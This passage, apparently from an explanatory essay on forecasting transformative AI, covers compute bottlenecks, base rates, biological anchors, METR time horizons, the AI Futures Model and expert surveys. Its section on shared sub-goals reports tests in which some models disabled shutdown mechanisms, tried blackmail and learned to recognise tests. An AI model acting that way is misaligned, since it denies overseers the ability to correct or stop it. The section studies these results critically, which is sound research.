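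When Whitfill and Wu counted computing power in the ordinary way, they estimated substitutability at 2.58, where anything above 1 means that labor can make up for a shortage of computing power. When they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make computing power a severe bottleneck. The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments near that size are the ones that matter.

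The data were also poor. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

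*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that targeted experiments are the best way to make progress. A company could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this would be expensive and suggest a cheaper option: asking research managers how much they would gain from doubling their researchers or their computing power. Until somebody does either, it seems reasonable to expect computing power to limit an explosion eventually, but not to rely on the limit being low.

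### Shared sub-goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the other argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence*. It holds that AI systems should share several sub-goals even if they have little else in common: staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping their goals unchanged. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*, and it doesn't require a fear of death or any other emotion. For example, neither a system that plays chess nor one that looks for cancer drugs can achieve anything after shutdown, so each has a reason to avoid it. Each can also do more with extra money and computing power, and each will do worse at its present goal if somebody gives it a different one.

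A simple count shows why the argument is attractive. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying in operation lets a system choose among 99 others. If each of the 100 outcomes is equally likely to be the one the system ranks highest, there is a 99% chance that it must stay in operation to reach that outcome.

A critic can reject several of the assumptions behind the count. Developers don't choose goals at random, and they might succeed in training a system to rank "shut down when asked" above everything else, in which case the other 99 outcomes wouldn't matter. A system may also have no stable goal that extends beyond its current task. Even a system with such a goal might gain nothing by resisting shutdown. If resistance almost always fails and leads to retraining, cooperation serves the goal better, and a system that expects to be replaced by a successor with the same goal has little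 reason to stay in operation. The argument therefore applies most strongly to systems that plan far ahead and are capable enough to resist successfully, which probably excludes most present systems.

Tests of recent models provide some evidence. In 2025, several research groups put leading models in simulated situations where finishing a task conflicted with an impending shutdown or replacement. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism, and some tried to blackmail the person responsible. How often this happened differed greatly between models, and small changes in the instructions often had a large effect. Some models from late 2025 and 2026 behaved much better in similar tests. But models have also become better at recognizing tests, so good behavior in one is weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

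These results support the argument, because Omohundro described this sort of behavior long before any system could show it, and it appeared in models whose developers had not tried to produce it. But they don't confirm his explanation. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and a model may be continuing such a story. Training that rewards finishing tasks could also teach a model to remove obstacles without any reasoning about its survival. To separate these explanations, researchers could vary whether shutdown prevents the model from achieving its goal. If a model resists just as often after it has finished its work, shared sub-goals are a poor explanation.

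If models resist because they are imitating stories, better training data might solve the problem. If they resist because resistance serves their goals, the problem should get worse as they become better at planning.

### Historical analogies

People who have no data about a new technology can also compare it with an old one. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are the obvious comparisons for transformative AI, since Karnofsky used them to define it. They show that economic growth can speed up enormously. The economist Robin Hanson roughly estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era. The first change made growth about 280 times faster, and the second about 60 times. Another change of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months.

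Two cases are little evidence for such an extraordinary conclusion. Someone who compares AI with electricity or the computer would expect growth to continue at about the same rate. Both technologies changed daily life, yet income per person in the United States grew at about 2% a year over the long run both before and after they spread. The arithmetic is sound in both comparisons, so the disagreement is about whether AI is more like farming or electricity, which is much the same as the original question.

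People can cite nuclear fission as evidence either that AI will cause a sudden shock or that it will spread slowly. Scientists discovered fission in December 1938, and less than seven years later the United States destroyed two cities with it, which suggests that a discovery can change the world almost at once. But in 1954 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted electricity "too cheap to meter," and nuclear power still supplies only about a tenth of the world's electricity.

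Analogies are more useful for suggesting what to examine than for supplying the answer. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling enriched uranium, which is scarce and hard to make. This suggests looking for an equivalent in AI. Advanced chips are also scarce and hard to make, but a trained model is a file that a thief can copy, so controls on chips would not stop existing models from spreading.

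The nuclear chain reaction is a closer match to Good's argument because it shares the mechanism as well as the dramatic result. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction grows if each fission causes more than one further fission on average, and dies out if it causes fewer. AI research differs because improvements become harder to find as it advances, so a reaction that starts could still die out. Enrico Fermi's team measured the average number of further fissions per fission in piles of uranium and graphite too small to sustain a reaction, and used it to calculate how large a pile they needed. In December 1942 the reaction started at about the size they had predicted. For AI, outsiders still have to estimate the equivalent number from engineers' opinions of their own productivity and incomplete information about how companies use their chips.

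## Can arrival dates be calculated from trends?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't imply a date, so forecasters have to estimate one from data. They have used the record of other ambitious research projects, the computing power of the human brain, the recent trend in what AI can do, and a model of how AI speeds up AI research. Each approach uses more information about AI than the last, and needs more assumptions. The estimates differ widely. In 2021 the simplest approach gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. In November 2026 forecasters using the most elaborate approach concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

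### Base rates

Someone who knew only that researchers had been trying to build AGI for decades without success could still estimate their chance of succeeding next year. Tom Davidson makes such an estimate in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

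He begins with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a success and one with a failure. AI research began as a field in 1956, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 real years without AGI. Adding the imaginary years gives one success in 66 years, so the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66. Repeating the calculation for each year through 2036 gives a total chance of about 20% that AGI arrives by the end of that year.

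The trouble is the starting point. One success in two imaginary years amounts to a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which nobody should have believed in 1956. Davidson therefore imagines a longer and less successful past. He prefers one success in 300 years, which makes the *first-trial probability*, *f*, 1/300. After *n* real years without AGI, the chance for the next year is

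1 ÷ (1/*f* + *n*)

In 2026 *n* is 70, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/370. The chance of ten more years without AGI is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 369/379, or 97.4%. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore about 2.6%. Davidson's figure from the same formula was higher, at 4% by 2036, because his forecast covered 16 years.

Seventy years of failure to build AGI only reduce the estimated annual chance of success from 1/300 to 1/370. Davidson points out that anyone who puts the chance by 2036 below about 5% must be relying mostly on a belief that AGI was always going to take hundreds or thousands of years, rather than on those failures.

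The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson chose it by comparing AGI with several reference classes. One is ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields set out to build, for which he lists 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years. Another is technologies that transformed work, which appear less than once a century and so suggest a value below 1/100. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 but considers all of these arguments fairly weak.

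He also had to decide what counts as one attempt. A year in which researchers use ten times as much computing power as before probably offers a better chance of success than a quiet year in the 1970s. When Davidson counted growth in research effort instead of calendar years, his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. When he counted growth in the computing power behind the largest AI systems, it rose to 15%. Combining the three, with some weight on AGI being impossible, gave him 8% overall. Other choices he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

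The method ignores how close AI is to AGI. Counting calendar years gives the same 2.6% whether or not AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI, but by 2026 it probably makes them too low.

He meant the result as a starting point that other evidence could change. Suppose AI's current abilities are 20 times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it isn't. The 2.6% then becomes 35%. But nobody can look up the figure of 20. It is a judgment about present-day AI, which the base rate doesn't help with, and most of the final answer comes from that judgment. The base rate does provide a check on people who start out nearly certain in either direction.

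### Comparisons with the brain

Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, used much more information about AI than Davidson in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). Longterm Wiki describes the report as one of the most cited formal attempts to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) compares the two approaches and explains that Cotra's roughly assumes that the biggest obstacle is the computing power needed for training.

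Cotra's calculation has four main steps:

1. Estimate how much computing the human brain does. Her central figure was about 10¹⁵ basic arithmetic operations per second.
2. Use the brain to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative model with current methods.
3. Estimate how much computing the largest AI project will be able to afford each year, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets.
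4. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

The second step is the hard one, and Cotra used several comparisons, or anchors. A person reaches adulthood and some professional skill in about a billion seconds, or 32 years, so a human lifetime of learning takes roughly 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to anchors between these two. For these, she started with a neural network about as powerful as a brain and extrapolated how much training data it would need. That depends heavily on whether the network can learn from tasks lasting seconds or needs tasks lasting months or years.

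A simplified example shows how the computing requirement becomes a date. Suppose training takes 10³¹ operations with today's algorithms and the largest budget buys 10²⁶. The gap is a factor of 100,000, or 16.6 doublings. If computing per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every 2.5 years, and budgets double every two years, the gap shrinks by 1.3 doublings a year and closes in about 13 years. Cotra used rates close to these, though she also assumed that budget growth would eventually slow.

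At the same rates, each additional factor of ten in the requirement delays the date by about two and a half years, so the 17 factors of ten between the lifetime and evolution anchors add up to more than 40 years. The median's place in that range depends on how much weight the forecaster gives each anchor, and brain science can't determine those weights.

In 2020, Cotra's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036, partly because she was using a somewhat lower bar for transformative AI and because training on short tasks seemed more likely to be enough.

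Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computing power so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988 and expected computers to match the brain by about 2010. Supercomputers reached roughly the speed he had in mind, but nobody knew how to make them think.

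This is a strong objection to treating any one anchor as a measurement, but a weaker one to a range as wide as Cotra's, which allows for AI far less efficient than a brain. The largest language models passed 10²⁴ operations around 2022 without transforming the economy, but she had given the lifetime anchor little weight.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress has held up less well. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, while she had assumed two to three years. At the faster rate, the 13 years in the example become seven. The method is useful for such checks because anyone who disagrees with the date can find and replace the input responsible.

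### Extending the time-horizon trend

Forecasters can measure what AI does and extend the trend, without reference to the brain. A lasting measure is hard to find because AI models soon get nearly everything right on most benchmarks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR dealt with this by putting easy and hard tasks on the same scale, the time they take a human expert.

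METR combined three sets of tasks. The easiest set has 66 small pieces of software work that take a person between one and 30 seconds, and the hardest has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. AI models attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results. The success rate usually falls as the tasks take people longer. The task length at which the curve reaches 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is always shorter.

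A model's 80% time horizon can be much shorter than its 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Both figures measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. A model might take ten minutes to do a task that takes a programmer five hours.

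The 80% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was 3.1 hours in spring 2026. Getting from there to 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year, takes 9.3 doublings (2,000 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 645 ≈ 2^9.3). The date then depends on how long each doubling takes:

| Time per doubling | Months to 2,000 hours | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months at first, then 10% less each time | 25 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 months | 37 | Spring 2029 |
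| 4 months at first, then 10% more each time | 57 | Early 2031 |
| 7 months | 65 | Late 2031 |

METR's first study, in March 2025, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR used a revised set of tasks and found a doubling time of about 4.3 months for the period since 2023. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the results as two trends, a fast one and an even faster one that began in 2024.

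The faster trend probably isn't just a result of which tasks METR chose. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted results that hadn't been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to models that reason at length before answering. But if companies got a one-time benefit from moving a lot of computing power into training for reasoning, progress could slow again once that move is complete.

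The measurements also become less precise as horizons get longer. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was about 16 hours, near the limit of METR's tasks, and METR warns that results at that level are noisy, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. Even for Opus 4.5, the upper end of the estimate was more than 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from too little data. Testing a 2,000-hour horizon directly would require paying experts to spend a year on each task.

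*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* argues that officials should care more about the slope of the trend than about the latest point. The arithmetic supports this. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 12 hours instead of 16, the difference is less than half a doubling and delays the date by under two months. Changing the doubling time, which sets the slope, from four months to seven delays the date by more than two years. But forecasters estimate the doubling time from the same points, which are increasingly uncertain.

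Second Thoughts argues that METR's study provides little evidence about when AI will be able to replace most workers, and that it is, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. METR's tasks come mostly from software and have clear goals and automatic scoring. An AI with a 2,000-hour horizon on such tasks, about one working year, might still be poor at work that depends on knowing an organization or persuading a client. The calculation gives a reasonable range of dates for a particular kind of programming ability, but using it to date transformative AI requires a separate argument connecting the two.

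### Adding feedback: the AI Futures Model

Extending a trend assumes that whatever produced it will continue. The AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model in December 2025 partly to represent what happens when AI itself becomes a cause of the trend. In the model's first stage, AI takes over more and more programming until it becomes an automated coder. In the second, it gets better at choosing research directions until it becomes a superhuman AI researcher. In the third, it progresses from there to superintelligence.

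The stages share a quantity called *effective compute*, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. More effective compute produces AI that codes faster and has better research taste. That AI improves the algorithms, which increases effective compute again. The forecasters also enter estimates of future chip supplies and of how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Because they are unsure about all these inputs, they give each one a range, run the model many times, and count how many runs reach each milestone by each date.

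They still need to decide how much effective compute an automated coder requires. By August 2026 they preferred to base this on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers, instead of the time horizon. Lifland and colleagues describe a simplified version that needs only three numbers. In Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates, the uplift was already 2, the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

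The result is very sensitive to the first number. Starting from the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's internal survey in April would bring the date forward to September 2027. Starting from 1.04, Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, would push it back to the spring of 2030. That bound came from a METR study that found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2 and that METR thought was biased downward. The five-month doubling time was also a judgment. Anthropic's surveys implied two months, or about three and a half after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose a longer figure partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

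The forecasters' medians moved a lot within a year:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

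The first change came mostly from the time-horizon trend. Kokotajlo and colleagues had expected a doubling time of about five and a half months, but after seeing new models, Kokotajlo revised this to four months and Eli Lifland to four and a half. Sales of coding agents had also grown very quickly. The medians don't show how uncertain these forecasts are. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

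In *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models* (2025), a blogger called titotal had identified a serious problem in an earlier model by some of the same forecasters. In one version of that model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. Like the shrinking doublings in an intelligence explosion, such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. That date is the same whether the current horizon is three hours or three seconds, so the measurement that the forecast appeared to be based on hardly affected it.

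Lifland and colleagues now list disagreement about the shape of this curve among the "huge weaknesses" of using time horizons. They found it encouraging that methods based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue gave similar dates for the automated coder. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and knew roughly what answer they had given before.

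### How fast is AI speeding up Anthropic?

The change in November came mostly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For the report, METR's staff spent 11 weeks inside the company, where they interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark results for unreleased models, figures on training and staffing, and internal surveys.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the company's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence it saw, METR estimated a speed-up of about two times on well-specified tasks and said that 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising.

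Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes two explanations METR offers for the difference. The earlier scores may have understated how good Anthropic's models were, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores are the better guide.

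Estimates also depend on whether they include unreleased models. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 alongside its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that the public could not use. Without access to those models, outsiders had good reason to see a smaller effect. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an analysis from before METR's report, concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

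It is harder to work out how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of it. It also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff mostly described AI as an assistant that rarely did important research by itself. In informal Slack polls, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these polls very little weight, because people answered quickly and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had also criticized a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

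The public can check only part of the argument. Anthropic's redactions to the report, originally about 100 pages long, included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster." His reason is sensible, but the redactions leave outsiders with only a benchmark index and METR's judgment.

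There are some reasons to trust that judgment. METR took no payment from Anthropic. It disclosed that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also criticized Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

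Trustworthy reviewers can still be wrong, and METR's staff disagreed among themselves about how to interpret what they saw. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved fastest. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary rate look like an acceleration. On the other hand, the index may miss some practical improvements. The evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but it is much weaker for distinguishing a speed-up of 1.4 from one of 2.

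### Why the forecast moved to 2027

The speed-up of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report is AI's contribution alone. It equals 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, they had run the AI Futures Model with each forecaster's inputs. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive, AI sped up progress that much by November 2026 in fewer than 4% of the runs.

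The percentage was so low because making all AI progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making researchers 1.7 times as productive. If half of past progress came from growth in computing power for training, and that growth has not sped up, then the other half, from better algorithms, must go 2.4 times as fast (½ × 1 + ½ × 2.4 = 1.7). If better algorithms depend equally on researchers and on computing power for experiments, doubling researchers' productivity makes algorithmic progress only about 1.4 times as fast. To reach 2.4, AI has to make researchers almost six times as productive (2.4² ≈ 5.8). These proportions are only illustrative, but Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made engineers twice as fast at coding, which is just one part of research.

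After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues tried several new ways to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
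| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters concluded that, barring a large deliberate slowdown, the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them extend a trend inside Anthropic over a year or so, and several depend on the company's own surveys or on METR's interpretation of its data. If those inputs are wrong, most of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

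The February 2027 estimate has a further weakness. It relies on the runs that match METR's figure, which are fewer than 5% of the original runs and use unusual combinations of inputs at the edge of what the forecasters had thought possible. Discarding the other runs makes sense if the model is sound and the figure is correct, but a result that far out may equally mean that the model has the wrong structure. The forecasters looked for the mistake and reached no strong conclusion. The date moved later when they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

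METR's figure could also be too high, and a forecaster who had thought a speed-up of 1.7 very unlikely should take that earlier doubt into account. If the forecaster had given it a 4% chance, and thinks METR would report roughly this figure 70% of the time if the speed-up was real and 15% of the time if it was smaller, the chance rises to 16%. A forecaster who thinks METR would make such a mistake only 2% of the time should raise it to about 59%. The real error rates are unknown, since METR has done this kind of assessment only once. With METR's low estimate of 1.3 for the total acceleration, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, close to what some outside researchers had expected for 2026.

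Others thought the forecasters had been slow. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself) argues that people at Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months, and that anyone who changed their mind a lot in November had probably been wrong to ignore them. The criticism is partly fair, but those people had money at stake, and the report provided the first check by outsiders.

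Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has few resolved forecasts and that nobody independent has properly tested its most influential models. A forecast for 2027 should help with the first problem because it will soon resolve. But it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if the companies slow down on purpose, the outcome won't clearly show whether the forecasting method was sound. Outsiders may also need a company's permission again to check the result.

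## How well do surveys, expert panels and tournaments predict AI?

A handful of people chose most of the inputs behind the forecast for 2027. Researchers have also forecast AI by combining estimates from many people, using surveys, a tournament, a standing panel and a procedure called Delphi. The outcomes of some of these forecasts are now known. Most groups underestimated AI benchmark results and company revenue, but were more accurate about AI's effects on the wider economy. The long-range forecasts, which people quote most often, remain almost untested.

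### Surveys of AI researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of experts from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. High-level machine intelligence here meant AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a fairly low bar.

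AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, runs the largest and longest series of such surveys, with a stricter definition of HLMI that covers every task. It writes to every researcher it can find who has recently published at leading AI venues. Its *FAQ* explains how it tries to get a fair sample. The 2023 invitations gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress," so that people worried about AI risk would have no more reason than others to respond, and AI Impacts paid respondents. About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part. Those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to respond, and they expect HLMI sooner, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

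In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, the response rate fell to 10% and the forecasts moved earlier again:

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The predicted date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years closer in a little over a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. AI Impacts had also expanded its survey from two venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues held similar views to those from the old ones. Surprisingly, forecasts for specific tasks changed much less than the HLMI forecast. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. This is partly because most of the tasks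 were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. But ChatGPT also seems to have changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their expectations about particular tasks.

The wording of the question affects the answers even more than that year of news did. Grace and colleagues randomly chose half of the respondents to receive a probability and give a date, while the other half received a date and gave a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers from 2023. When asked how many years it would take to reach even odds of HLMI, researchers gave a median answer of 20. When asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, they gave a median of only 30%, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years. Because the versions were assigned at random, the wording alone moved the date by about two decades. The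 published date of 2047 combines both versions. The wording effect matters less for comparisons between surveys, because AI Impacts used both versions each time.

Grace and colleagues also made an indirect forecast by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, then assuming progress would continue at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years to human level, five years sooner than the direct forecast for HLMI and 74 years sooner than the forecast for full automation of labor.

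The published date also depends on how the analyst combines the answers. Suppose three researchers give chances of 5%, 5% and 95% that AI will reach some milestone by 2050. The mean is 35%, which none of them believes, while the median is 5%. AI Impacts uses the mean. Adamczewski prefers the median, though with very low confidence, and also combines the questions about tasks and occupations. In his version, the chance of full automation reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. With the mean and the question about tasks alone, those dates are 2031, 2047 and 2110. The mean for the question about occupations doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because some researchers thought full automation almost impossible.

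Adamczewski found that people report the forecast date for automating all tasks far more often than the much later date for automating all occupations. He recommends giving a range of dates and showing how much the experts disagree. In his analysis, the median forecast is a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, but a quarter of the researchers put that chance below 1% and another quarter above 60%.

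Only a few of the researchers' forecasts about timing can be checked so far. The clearest failures are in mathematics, where AI did in less than three years what they had expected to take more than twenty. In 2023 they also gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment processing website from scratch, or fine-tune a language model by itself. AI agents that finish day-long software jobs can probably do both already, so the 2028 date looks too late, if anything.

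Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey that AI Impacts used again later, 15 got later dates in the newer surveys. This may not show the opposite error, that researchers were originally too optimistic, because AI Impacts kept tasks on the list even if AI could arguably already do them. People who answer in years from now can't give a date in the past, so a finished task may get a later date in each survey.

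These forecasts are also easier to prove too late than too early, because the researchers were estimating when a leading lab *could* do a task. If AI does the task before the forecast date, the forecast was clearly too late. If the date passes and no AI has done it, a lab may still have been able to and chosen not to. A list of the surveys' known errors will therefore contain mostly underestimates of AI, even if the researchers overestimated it just as often. AI Impacts itself describes the forecasts as rough estimates.

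### A tournament with superforecasters

AI researchers know the technology, but most have no training in forecasting, while superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but generally know less about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 contest in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers made forecasts in four stages over four months. Participants had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The contest ended on October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out.

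By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. These 38 questions covered subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts. Three of the questions were about scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and a fourth was about an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Longterm Wiki reports that, across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

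The four outcomes were far from independent. Anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have been wrong on all four for the same reason, so the results are closer to one large mistake than to four. If the outcomes had been independent, all four would happen together about once in 11,000 tries at a 9.7% chance each, or about once in 270 at 24.6% each.

An earlier contest, in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organized forecasts of AI benchmark scores, had similar results. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters kept underestimating progress while machine learning researchers' forecasts improved. Superforecasters became known mostly for answering geopolitical questions, where assuming slow change usually makes forecasts more accurate, but the same assumption led them to underestimate AI benchmark scores.

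The tournament's main subject was the risk of human extinction. Longterm Wiki gives the median estimate of the risk from AI by 2100 as 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. The organizers had also hoped to learn whether good short-range forecasters see long-range risks differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that people who had done well on the resolved questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than people who had done badly.

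### A standing panel

A single survey or tournament shows what people thought at one time. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed the same people every month since June 2025 and is due to continue through 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts, including 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. It also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The expert groups gave similar forecasts, and economists, for instance, were not systematically more skeptical than people in the AI industry.

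The expert panel's median forecast was that AI would score 33% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score within weeks of the late 2025 survey closing. However, the hard part had only 15 problems. The best models had each solved one when the panel answered, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven points, so luck affects the score.

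The experts' spring 2026 forecast for time horizons, which a new model almost met before the survey closed, shows more clearly what went wrong. Their forecast fits METR's original estimate that time horizons double about every seven months, whether or not they calculated it that way. At that rate, a time horizon of 1.5 hours would grow in a little over eight months to the 3.4 hours they forecast. METR's newer estimate of 4.3 months would have given about 5.8 hours.

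In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The experts' median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

Panelists gave the 2050 date on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5) rather than even, and reaches 50% only in the later 2050s. For this question, AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists. Experts with the same definition can disagree about whether AGI is already here, so the panel might take years to agree.

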